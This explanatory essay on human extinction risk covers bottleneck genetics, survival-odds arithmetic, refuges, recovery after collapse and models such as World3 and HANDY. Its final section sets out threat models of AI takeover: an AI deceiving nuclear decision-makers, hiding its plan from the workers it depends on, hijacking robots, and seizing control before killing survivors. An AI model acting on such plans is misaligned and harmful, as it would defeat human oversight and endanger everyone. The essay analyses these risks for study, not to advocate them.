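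Hu and colleagues (Science, 2023) inferred from the genomes of living people that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for about 117,000 years. If they are right, a very small population can survive for a very long time. Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened, because different methods do not find it in the same kind of data. Even if it did, those ancestors already knew how to live in their surroundings, whereas most survivors of a modern collapse would not.

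A large number of survivors might not form a viable population if they lived too far apart. In Rodriguez's third case, the 800,000 survivors could form 80,000 groups of ten. Each group would then have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, England, to find another, according to a rough calculation that leaves out oceans and mountains. Rivers, roads and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places. But groups might avoid one another for fear of disease or attack, and extinction would become more likely if they all did so for a whole generation. Rodriguez thinks avoidance lasting that long is extremely unlikely, since people would gain a great deal from working together once the danger had faded.

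### When all the groups could fail together

If each of *n* groups has the same chance *s* of lasting, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them lasts is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If 100 groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, 95 of them will die out on average. But the chance that at least one survives, and humanity with it, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent.

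Rodriguez uses the same reasoning to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. The table gives some of the results for 800,000 survivors.

| How the survivors are divided | Chance that any one group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

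Rodriguez would put the chance that a group of 10,000 dies out at 90 percent at most, which makes human extinction very unlikely. For a group of 100,000, she would put it at 80 percent at most. Extinction is more likely in this second case, even though each group is safer, because there are only eight groups.

All these results assume that groups fail independently. Now suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a single cause ends all 100 groups at once (a common-cause failure). The chance that at least one group lasts falls from 99.4 percent to 0.8 × 99.4, or about 80 percent. Doubling the groups to 200 would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

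Some of the threats that surviving groups would share are physical. Nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, though some regions would suffer much less than others. An organism that persisted in the environment, as mirror bacteria might, could keep reaching new groups. Even the worst natural disasters are usually more local. In 1931, their deadliest year in the last century, they killed less than 0.2 percent of the world's people.

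Other common causes are social. Survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust, which would make it harder to cooperate. Groups that relied on trade with one another could all starve when it stopped. One commenter on the study thinks most of the extinction risk from war lies in a possible future with millions of nuclear weapons, large stocks of engineered diseases and billions of armed drones that hunt down survivors. With such weapons, a decision by a few leaders could kill groups on every continent.

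Rodriguez argues that a large loss of population would make the surviving groups more independent. Travel would be harder, so diseases and armies would spread less easily, and some groups would have more farmers or more useful supplies than others. This is a good argument if people are spread over several regions. If only one region remained habitable, all the survivors might gather there, and one drought or war could affect them all.

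Even if groups of survivors never meet, an analyst who is unsure about something that affects them all can't treat their chances as independent. Suppose farming would be either manageable, giving each group a 5 percent chance of lasting, or almost impossible, giving each a 0.01 percent chance. If both are equally likely, the average chance for a group is about 2.5 percent. Putting that average into the formula for 100 groups gives a 92 percent chance that at least one lasts. But the correct answer is about 50 percent, the average of 99.4 percent if farming is manageable and 1 percent if it is almost impossible. An analyst who averages each factor separately in Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors' formula can make a similar mistake. A confident estimate for many groups therefore requires good evidence about what they all have in common, such as how well people with little experience can farm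 in a damaged climate.

### Refuges

If common causes are the main danger, preparing a few refuges that could survive what would kill everyone else makes sense. In the example with 100 groups, the total chance of extinction is about 20 percent. A refuge with a 50 percent chance of surviving the common cause would cut that roughly in half, a larger reduction than another hundred ordinary groups could provide.

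Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, have studied whether island nations could serve as refuges from a global catastrophe. In 2020 they compared 20 island states' suitability in an extreme pandemic, using data on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. In a later study of nuclear winter and other sudden losses of sunlight, they looked for islands that could still feed their people. The same three countries did well, along with the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

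Food alone would not keep a modern society running. Boyd and Wilson examined New Zealand in more detail and found that, without trade, it would struggle to supply energy and make essential parts. They warn that such failures could cause society to break down rapidly, even in a country with plenty to eat. That might be a disaster for New Zealanders and for anyone who hoped their country would help rebuild the world, but people with farmland, livestock and fish could still keep the species alive.

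Refuges can also share weaknesses. Australia and New Zealand are close neighbours, and both might receive large numbers of refugees or become targets in a war. Several refuges with different climates, trading partners and enemies would be safer than one larger refuge. The place where people are most likely to survive may not be the best place to rebuild industry.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Survivors who avoided extinction for a generation might still never regain a complex civilisation. There are some encouraging historical examples, several of them in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, whose chapter on collapse is summarised by the video series A Happier World. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but the population recovered within about two centuries and the plague did little harm to Europe's technological development. The atomic bomb killed about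 140,000 people in Hiroshima, yet some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade.

These recoveries are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and Europe kept its farms, towns and many of its institutions through the Black Death. Rome may be a better warning, since the city took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak population. But Rome's decline left large civilisations elsewhere untouched. According to A Happier World, no event in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so nobody has seen how people recover from a greater global loss.

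Older societies offer more cases, though they were far simpler. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) divides the rise of civilisation into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, then to pre-industrial societies, and finally to a global civilisation. To estimate how long the first stage might take again, Jehn uses the time regions took to recover from prehistoric falls in population, which was 100 to 500 years for most of them. Jehn accepts that this is only a proxy, because growing back to an earlier population may be easier than learning to farm again.

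Survivors would have some advantages over the first farmers. If 99 percent of people died, the remaining 80 million would roughly equal the world population in 2500 BC, but they would have books, improved crops and huge amounts of metal already mined. In a later post on technological stagnation, Rodriguez considered farming very likely to re-emerge but was less certain about industry.

Fuel is the main reason for that difference. The first industrial societies used coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it. Dartnell argued in the 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes* that an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult. Charcoal, wind and running water can replace coal for some purposes, but making enough iron, glass and cement without it would require a lot of wood. MacAskill therefore wants to leave the remaining accessible coal in the ground, which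 would also avoid the harm to the climate from burning it. A smaller population would need much less fuel than eight billion people do, but would have fewer workers to mine what remained.

Social conditions could matter as much as fuel. China industrialised quickly in the twentieth century with the help of trade and technology from richer countries. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no richer countries to help. Survivors could have a working steam engine and a complete set of manuals and still lack the surplus food, stable government or enough customers to make a factory worth building.

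*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* describes a split between people who want to make recovery more likely and others who think it is already likely enough. Haydn Belfield is closer to the second view. By his own summary, his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) concludes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be unrecoverable, though neither outcome can be ruled out. He is more concerned about which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. This concern is partly about values, but it also can't be addressed with a model that includes only people and power stations.

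*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares catastrophe with three other very long-term paths for humanity: staying much as it is, transforming itself through technology, and expanding into space. A society could suffer a catastrophe and later return to one of the other paths. So unless nobody is left, the number of people alive a year after a disaster is a poor measure of its long-term effect.

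### A second catastrophe

A slow recovery would give later disasters more time to strike a weakened population. If the risk of extinction is constant at *μ* a year until recovery after *T* years, the chance of dying out first is

1 − *e*^(−*μT*)

How long *Homo sapiens* has survived is a rough guide to *μ* for natural hazards, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method uses it to set an upper limit of about 1 in 87,000 a year. At this rate, survivors who took 300 years to recover would have a 0.3 percent chance of dying out first. If they took 20,000 years, which Hanson allows for a recovery from a hundred people, the chance would be about 21 percent. The longer record of the genus *Homo* gives a tighter limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, which would lower the chance over 20,000 years to about 2 percent.

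These figures could be too high, because they use upper limits on the natural risk. They could also be too low, because early humans had skills that modern survivors might lack and did not inherit a damaged climate or abandoned weapons and laboratories. If one of those hazards raised the annual risk to 1 in 1,000 for 300 years, the chance of extinction over that period would be 26 percent. The rate is invented, but the example shows that a short period of severe danger can add more to the chance of extinction than thousands of years of natural risk.

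The first catastrophe can also cause the second, as in Kemp's example of a war that stops a programme for cooling the planet. Hunger after one war might start another.

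## What models of society and the economy can predict

Recovery from a collapse depends on how the survivors work, trade and govern themselves, so forecasting it requires a model of society. Researchers have built such models since the 1970s, but mostly to study whether a working civilisation would break down. The models are much less useful for predicting whether anyone would be left alive.

Many of these models rely on feedback, in which a change in a quantity eventually causes further change in that same quantity. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a review of explanations for collapse, gives two examples. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a growing population reduces its food supply until shortages stop the growth. The economist Ester Boserup replied in the twentieth century that population pressure also leads people to invent more productive ways of farming, which supports further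 growth. Collapse becomes possible when shortages are delayed, because a population can then grow far beyond what its land can support.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known model of this kind is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, a group of economists and scientists. Donella Meadows and her co-authors published the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as one region. Roman counts 16 main variables in the model, such as population, farmland and pollution, and 80 fixed parameters.

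In the "standard run", which uses the parameters that best matched past data, population and industry grow until the easily mined resources run low. Each tonne then takes more machinery and energy to extract, which leaves less investment to replace worn-out factories. As industrial output falls, farms and hospitals lose the supplies they depend on, so food production drops and death rates rise. According to Resilience, a website about sustainability, industrial output in this run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Billions of people are still alive in 2100, so the run ends in severe decline, not extinction.

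In another run, with much better technology but continued industrial growth, output and population still peaked in this century and then fell. In a different run, the world reached a steady state with little loss of life, but only after drastic action to limit pollution and population growth.

Several researchers have since compared these runs with what happened. Graham Turner found that the data matched the standard run most closely. Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* compared newer data with four runs. In the two that fit best, growth stops within a decade or so and then reverses, but only one ends in collapse. The differences in fit were rarely large.

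That is a weak test, because the runs resemble one another while the world economy is growing and separate only after growth stops. The next decade should therefore be more informative than the past five. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, also point out that non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution, the quantities that cause the decline, are not easy to assess from the available data. A run could match the data on population and food production very well and still be badly wrong about how close the world is to a limit.

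*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the parameters of the World3 model to fit recent data better. In the recalibrated model, growth still turned to collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peaked higher and a few years later than before. Because the model was refitted to those data, they can't independently test its new forecast.

### Overuse and inequality in HANDY

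*Modeling inequality and use of resources in the collapse or sustainability of societies* (2014), by Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay, presents a much simpler model called Human and Nature Dynamics (HANDY). It has four variables: the number of commoners, who do all the work; the number of elites, who live off what commoners produce; nature, a stock of renewable resources; and wealth, the store of food and goods that both groups consume.

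| Variable | Change per year | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Commoners, *C* | *bC* − *m*₁*C* | births minus deaths |
| Elites, *E* | *bE* − *m*₂*E* | births minus deaths |
| Nature, *N* | *gN*(*K* − *N*) − *δCN* | regrowth minus what commoners extract |
| Wealth, *W* | *δCN* − *sφC* − *κsφE* | extraction minus what commoners and elites consume |

Here *b* is the birth rate, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the death rates, *g* sets how fast nature regrows and *K* is its maximum level. The amount each commoner extracts depends on *δ* and on how much nature is left. A commoner's full ration is *s*, and an elite's is *κ* times as large. When wealth runs short, everyone receives only a share *φ* of their full ration. In the paper's standard settings, each group has a birth rate of 3 percent a year. The death rate is 1 percent for people who have at least a commoner's full ration, and rises towards 7 percent for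 others as their food runs out.

Overuse alone can cause a collapse, even in a society without elites. Commoners' births and deaths balance when they receive two-thirds of the full ration. To supply this, each person must extract *δN* = 2*s*/3, so in a steady state

*N* = 2*s*/(3*δ*)

The harder each person extracts (a larger *δ*), the less nature is left. The number of people that nature can support is

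*C* = 3*gN*(*K* − *N*)/(2*s*)

which is highest when nature is at half its capacity. If people extract somewhat faster than this, the population overshoots and then settles at a lower level. At four times the ideal rate, the paper's simulated society went through repeated booms and collapses. At 5.5 times the ideal rate, people stripped nature almost bare, and the population died away.

Inequality can cause a collapse even when *δ* is at its ideal value. Suppose elites consume ten times as much as commoners (*κ* = 10). When commoners receive two-thirds of a ration and their numbers are steady, elites receive nearly seven rations each. Their death rate stays at 1 percent, so their numbers grow by 2 percent a year and double about every 35 years. They use up more and more of the wealth, and commoners begin to starve. The elites stop growing in number only when commoners are down to 7 percent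 of a ration, and by then the number of commoners is falling by 3.6 percent a year. With fewer workers there is less to eat, and finally the elites starve too, leaving hardly anyone alive to use nature when it recovers.

*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the model's two classes with a single population and adds a stock of resources, such as fossil fuels, that never regrows. It also limits how much each person can extract, however plentiful the resources are.

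If each person consumes a fixed amount *γ* and can extract at most *h* from renewable resources, a population can last only if *γ* is less than *h*. When *γ* is larger, non-renewable resources make up the difference until they run out. A larger initial stock of these raises the peak population and delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A very large stock can delay the collapse for so long that the society appears stable.

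Late action sometimes prevented collapse. In one run that was heading for collapse, Badoual and colleagues cut the extraction rate from 2.5 to 1.4 when the reserves were nearly gone. Nature recovered, but the population still died out because people consumed too much. When the researchers also cut consumption to a basic level at the same time, the population survived. A slightly later or smaller change would have failed. Lasting damage to nature's ability to regrow was much more dangerous than temporary damage, and in several runs it made recovery impossible.

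### Why a modelled population of zero is not extinction

Badoual and colleagues call some of these outcomes extinction because the population in the model approaches zero. That result follows from the model's simplifications and is not evidence that real people would all die.

Both versions of HANDY describe one society living off one shared environment, with no separate regions and nowhere to migrate, so when the economy fails, it fails for everyone. The model therefore assumes the perfect common-cause failure that an argument for extinction would have to establish. A hundred separate societies with different soils, customs and extraction rates would not all run out of food together. Patry and colleagues have added natural disasters, wars and migrations to HANDY as random shocks. According to Badoual and colleagues, small shocks did little to change where the simulated society ended up.

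Survivors in the model also cannot leave the failing economy and live off the land. In the 2014 version, elites starve even as farmland recovers, because the equations include no way for them to work. Akhavan and Yorke changed this in 2020 by letting some elites become commoners, and found that this sometimes prevented the collapse.

In the 2026 version, people can reduce their consumption only to a fixed minimum. Badoual and colleagues explain that this minimum is what a society needs to maintain structures such as health care, education and security, rather than what a human body needs to stay alive. People who could no longer pay for schools and police might well lose their civilisation, but many could go on farming.

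The slow pace of the decline is another reason for doubt. In the 2014 HANDY model, a starving population shrinks by at most 4 percent a year. At that rate, eight billion people would fall to 800,000 after about 230 years and to one person after about 570 years. The famine would have to continue everywhere throughout that time, even though there would be fewer people to feed each year. HANDY is a reasonable way to explore how inequality or overuse of natural resources might bring down a complex society, but it can't show what would happen to the survivors.

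### A thousand years of collapse and recovery

HANDY's simulated societies sometimes recover, depending on the parameters. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis instead built recovery into their model in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026). The technosphere is all of a civilisation's technology and what it produces. The researchers took ten imagined futures for humanity from earlier work and simulated each 200 times over 1,000 years.

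A civilisation in this model begins with a stock of resources, uses a fixed amount each year and steadily improves its technology. It collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. The yearly chance of such a disaster, called the hazard rate, ranges from zero in five of the futures to 0.5 percent in the most dangerous one. After a collapse, part of the technology survives, and nothing grows for a set number of years. Then a fraction of the original resources becomes available again and growth resumes.

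The table shows six of the futures. The third column is the initial stock divided by yearly use.

| Future | Hazard rate per year | Years until resources first run out | Share of the 1,000 years active | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | Never | 100% | 0 |
| Transhumanism | 0.05% | 25,000 | 99% | None in two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0 | 690 | 91% | 1.5 |
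| Ouroboros | 0 | 615 | 87% | 2 |
| Restoration | 0.1% | 267 | 57% | 7.5 |
| Living with the Land | 0 | 240 | 38% | 6.6 |

The result for Living with the Land is easy to reproduce by hand. The civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years and regains a tenth of its original resources, which last 24 years before it collapses again. This cycle then repeats. In 1,000 years the civilisation is active for 240 years and then for six periods of 24 years, which is 384 years in total, or 38 percent of the time.

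Blanco and colleagues varied four parameters to see which mattered most. In all but one of the futures that collapsed, the most important were how fast people used resources and what fraction of those resources they regained after a collapse. The hazard rate mattered most in the remaining future, called Sword of Damocles. Its resources would last 1,600 years, but with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, it has only a 0.7 percent chance of avoiding a random disaster for 1,000 years.

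These findings depend heavily on how the researchers set up the model. Golden Age can't collapse, because it uses up no resources and has no random disasters. The researchers chose the recovery values to fit each story, and say the values are "not based on empirical observation". They also found that the share of technology surviving a collapse had almost no effect, but this is because the model counts a civilisation as active whenever it has resources, however little technology it has left. In the last three active periods of Living with the Land, for example, technology stays below a fifth of its starting level.

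Extinction can't happen in this model. Its equations restart growth within about a century, even after a disaster that the paper calls existential, so the study isn't evidence that humanity would recover from a collapse. If humanity would recover, researchers can use the model to explore how stored seeds, written knowledge or slower use of resources might shorten the bad periods.

### From failed harvests to failing states

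Another approach starts with the evidence for each link in a chain of events. Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024), in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, did this for the path from climate change through food shortages to the collapse of societies. They screened about 3,000 papers and kept 41 that used data from 1990 or later. For each paper they drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then merged the diagrams into a single map with 39 variables and 105 links.

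One path through the map begins with a drought that ruins a harvest. Food prices rise, and people who can't afford to eat may starve, fight or leave. Those who leave may strain food supplies and services in another country. Fighting disrupts farming and weakens the government, which makes the next shortage worse. The map contains about 32,000 feedback loops like this one.

The evidence for these links is uneven. Of the 41 studies, 20 were about conflict, 12 about emigration and only nine about starvation. Researchers studied the link between hunger and conflict mainly with statistics, and the links from hunger to migration and death mainly with interviews and surveys. About two-thirds of the studies covered single countries or regions, mostly in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Scientists know fairly well how little food a person can survive on, but nobody has found a comparable threshold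 at which hunger leads to war or mass emigration.

The map has the least evidence for its final step, from starvation, conflict or emigration to the collapse of a society. No study in the collection made that connection, because there has been no modern collapse of the kind historians describe. Richards and colleagues therefore had to use these three kinds of population loss as stand-ins for collapse. They left the breakdown of institutions, which is harder to measure, for later work.

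The stand-ins are even weaker for extinction. Emigration reduces the population of the country people leave, but not of the world. It may even save lives, for example if people move towards the poles to escape the heat. The map also has no timing or quantities, so it can't show whether a drought would lead to a few riots or the fall of a government. Models with prices and trade, like those of food supply after a nuclear war, could fill in part of the map.

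### Growth that creates danger and pays for safety

Economists who write about extinction usually begin with technology. New technology makes people richer, and some of it gives them new ways to destroy themselves. But richer people can spend more on safety.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, put this in a simple form in a lecture published as the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). The probability of extinction *P* depends on dangerous capability *A* and defensive capacity *D*:

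*P* = *P*(*A*, *D*)

It rises with *A* and falls with *D*. For engineered diseases, *A* would include cheap DNA synthesis and *D* would include vaccines and disease surveillance. If *M* is the effort people put into reducing the risk, the effect of a little more effort is

d*P*/d*M* = (∂*P*/∂*A*)(∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*P*/∂*D*)(∂*D*/∂*M*)

The first term is the change in risk from restraining dangerous capability, and the second is the change from building defences. Both are negative, so either kind of effort lowers the risk.

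Leigh expects *A* to grow too fast compared with *D*. A company that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the profit, whereas the benefits of a safeguard go mostly to other people, including rivals, foreigners and future generations. Each country also has a reason to let others pay for protection. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is proportional to *A*/*D*. If *A* grows by 5 percent a year and *D* by 3 percent, the risk doubles about every 36 years. This part of the theory is economic because the outcome depends on prices, profits and policy.

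Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper last revised in January 2026, that faster economic growth can reduce the total risk in two ways. If a certain stage of technology is dangerous, faster growth gets people through it sooner. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption also matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk may then rise at first and later fall.

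Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous stage lasts 100 years with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 9.5 percent. If growth were twice as fast, so that the stage lasted 50 years, the total would be about 4.9 percent. But if faster growth also doubled the yearly risk, for example because people had less time to test new inventions, the total would return to about 9.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk in such cases, or when policy fails badly enough. The disagreement about whether to slow down is therefore partly about whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it quickly.

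None of this explains how people would die. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent catastrophe as a hazard rate, the chance per year that civilisation ends. Leigh uses a survival term that equals one while humanity exists and zero after extinction. He would also set it to zero after a catastrophe that permanently rules out recovery, so in his equation a world of farmers who never rebuild could count the same as a world with no people. That may be convenient for deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it does not distinguish collapse from extinction.

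Growth models help to explain what Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call *c*, the chance that a catastrophe starts, and perhaps *g*, the chance that it becomes global. They take *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone, as given. An economist who put the annual chance of a global nuclear war at 1 percent and used that as the hazard rate for extinction would be assuming that every such war kills everyone. If only one such war in a thousand did, the correct rate would be 1 in 100,000 per year. The economist would have to estimate the fraction of wars that cause extinction from studies of soot, harvests and survivors.

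### Testing a model when nothing like it has happened

Modellers usually test a model by comparing its results with events they did not use to build it. This is difficult for collapses, which are rare and poorly recorded. Roman warns that a detailed simulation of an ancient society may become "a very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise", because many combinations of assumptions could produce the same result. One such simulation represents individual households in the Long House Valley in Arizona, where people lived until about 1300. Even if the simulated population rises and falls at the right times, it may do so for the wrong reasons.

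Very simple models are easier to understand but can fit almost anything. In 1998 the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor used two variables, population and resources, to explain how the people of Rapa Nui (Easter Island) cut down their forests and suffered a massive population crash. Their equations can produce the crash, but according to Badoual and colleagues, recent research on the island's farmland and on ancient genomes has shown that the crash never happened. Leigh still used the story in the 2026 lecture as an example of a society that acted too late.

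Roman also objects to explanations that blame a single drought, invasion or class conflict. Most societies had survived similar troubles before the one that supposedly destroyed them. A good model would have to explain why the earlier ones did not cause a collapse, and researchers who study only fallen societies can't test whether it does.

Past collapses were regional. Roman notes that catastrophes have rarely reached far enough to cause a widespread collapse. Richards and colleagues add that the historical cases are all more than a century old and mostly involve fairly isolated societies. A modern country can import food after a bad harvest, but it may also depend on imports that suddenly stop. Trade may therefore make a worldwide collapse either more or less likely than the historical cases suggest.

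One alternative is to estimate how long humanity will last without considering what might end it. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott assumed only that we are not living at a special time in our species' history. On that assumption, there is a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of its total lifespan. If *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, it should last between 1/39 and 39 times its current age from now, or between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. Roman finds this range too wide to be informative and questions whether the present is an ordinary time, given how quickly population and technology have changed.

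Badoual and colleagues conclude that modellers should look for possible outcomes and the factors that drive them, rather than try to make precise forecasts. This is a sensible limit for models of collapse. Extinction is harder still to model, because the model has to extrapolate far beyond any loss that people have experienced.

For example, suppose that output per survivor after a disaster is *pᵃ* times its normal level, where *p* is the share of people still alive. A disaster that kills 10 percent of people then reduces output per survivor to 99 percent of normal if *a* is 0.1, and to 97 percent if *a* is 0.3. Economists would struggle to tell these apart in real data. But after a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people, output per survivor would be 40 percent of normal if *a* is 0.1, and 6 percent if *a* is 0.3. Survivors might be able to maintain some machinery at 40 percent but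 not at 6 percent.

Researchers can test parts of a social model, such as how often governments ban food exports when prices rise, or how much people stay at home during an epidemic. These tests could improve estimates of how many people would die in a disaster. They can't show how the last few thousand people would die, because humans have never gone extinct and there is no such case to compare with the model.

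## Takeover by AI systems

In most disasters, some people would survive because they lived far away or had stored enough food. Those advantages might not protect anyone from AI systems that controlled the world's weapons, factories and communications, because such systems could search for survivors for as long as they needed. Some researchers therefore expect a takeover by AI systems to end in human extinction. Others think that many people, or even everyone, might survive under the systems' control.

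In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power. He counts systems as misaligned if they act egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other group of people controls them. People could also lose their influence slowly, without any such seizure.

### What an AI would need to kill everyone

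RAND's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it met all four requirements that Vermeer lists in Scientific American. The table shows what kind of question each requirement raises.

| Requirement | Kind of question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Technical, and partly social | How developers train the AI, and what people ask it to do |
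| Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | Physical and technical, and partly social | What machines can do, how secure they are, and what access people grant |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Social | Whom people trust, who is watching, and who would raise the alarm |
| The ability to continue without human support | Physical and economic | Whether machines can supply their own power, parts and repairs |

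The need for human help raises social questions in a study that otherwise treats human behaviour as fixed. According to The Sociable, RAND considered three ways AI might bring about the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The number of warheads limits the damage in all three cases, but we can't use it to predict whether a general would believe a false warning.

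An AI's ability to keep its plan secret would also depend on people. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI needed 30 years to produce enough industrial gas to overheat the planet, that 100 people knew the purpose, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that nobody exposed it would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The AI could improve its chances by keeping workers from knowing what the gases were for. A forecast would have to estimate how many people would know, how loyal they would be and whether anyone would listen if they spoke out.

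An AI trying to kill everyone would need machines that could replace the workers who keep it running before it attacked. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, according to RAND's report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working before it could reach the isolated communities that the disease had missed.

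RAND's team also notes that an attacker might combine methods. A pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. The strikes would kill some of the people who had survived infection, but they would be less effective against small groups that had avoided infection by living far from any population centre.

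Progress on one requirement could make the others easier to meet. For example, an AI that was very good at persuasion might get people to give it access to physical systems and maintain its hardware. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

### How much of this AI can do now

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI's capabilities and risks, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have already acted on real computer systems without authorisation.

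Axios's list does not include the ability to keep power stations and factories running without people. An AI might therefore acquire every ability on the list, and perhaps seize control, while still depending on human workers. It would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive, at least until robots could do their jobs.

Robots are becoming more common for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND publication, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) say that millions are already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. Because many could share a security flaw, one software update or successful hack might turn a large number against their owners. They consider it plausible that someone will soon build a robot that can do a wide range of physical work under the direction of an AI that matches people at any intellectual task, but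 they say many practical problems remain.

The range of work robots can do matters more here than how many there are. A million delivery drones could do great damage, but they couldn't repair a turbine or run a chip factory. To do without human support, machines would have to mine, refine, transport, build and repair everything they needed, including more machines. Vermeer and colleagues recommend favouring specialised robots and banning especially dangerous combinations of abilities, which would make it harder for machines to become independent of people. But they expect most restrictions to have some economic cost, and a country that adopted them might fall behind its rivals. Whether machines could do all the work they depend on is therefore partly a matter of what companies find profitable and what governments allow.

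Automation could also make it harder to recover from an attack. If robots did most maintenance, there might be too few trained people to restore services after the robots failed or someone hijacked them. Vermeer and colleagues describe attacks that would be national catastrophes, but they don't claim that hijacked robots would find and kill every person on Earth.

Governments would have some chance to respond. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US officials advising the president. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, since the answer would shape the international response. A real government that blamed another country might retaliate against it, even though the two would need to cooperate to stop the AI.

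### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, objects that RAND tested the wrong kind of attack. People who take power by force usually show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people.

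The Observatory argues that an AI could take control in a similar way, perhaps with the help of people it had hired or won over. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any pace. It could kill off isolated communities one at a time over centuries, so it would not need a pathogen that killed everyone at once.

This is a strong objection to treating RAND's results as a limit on the risk from AI. The physical obstacles that RAND found mostly make it hard to kill people who are free to hide, move or fight back, and they matter much less if nobody can resist. But the figure of 0.01 percent is too low as a guide to what a takeover would require. When the Dutch surrendered, German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. The Dutch also knew whom to surrender to and could expect most people to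 survive.

The Nazi occupation of the Netherlands shows that a conquered population's survival depends heavily on the conqueror's aims. Control of the country allowed the Nazis and their collaborators to murder more than 100,000 people, around three-quarters of the country's Jews. Most other Dutch people survived, because the occupiers did not aim to kill them and had uses for their labour. Control makes mass killing far easier, but it doesn't give a conqueror a reason to kill everyone.

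The objection lowers the first threshold from killing everyone to taking control, and leaves open what an AI would do after it had taken control. Two analysts who disagreed about that could give very different estimates of extinction, even if they agreed about everything RAND studied and about the chance of a takeover.

Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

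### Why an AI in control might kill people

Lawfare's comment is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they argue that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task) could destroy humanity and would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.

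Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Here, an AI "cares" about people if its objectives give some weight to what happens to them, whether or not it has feelings.

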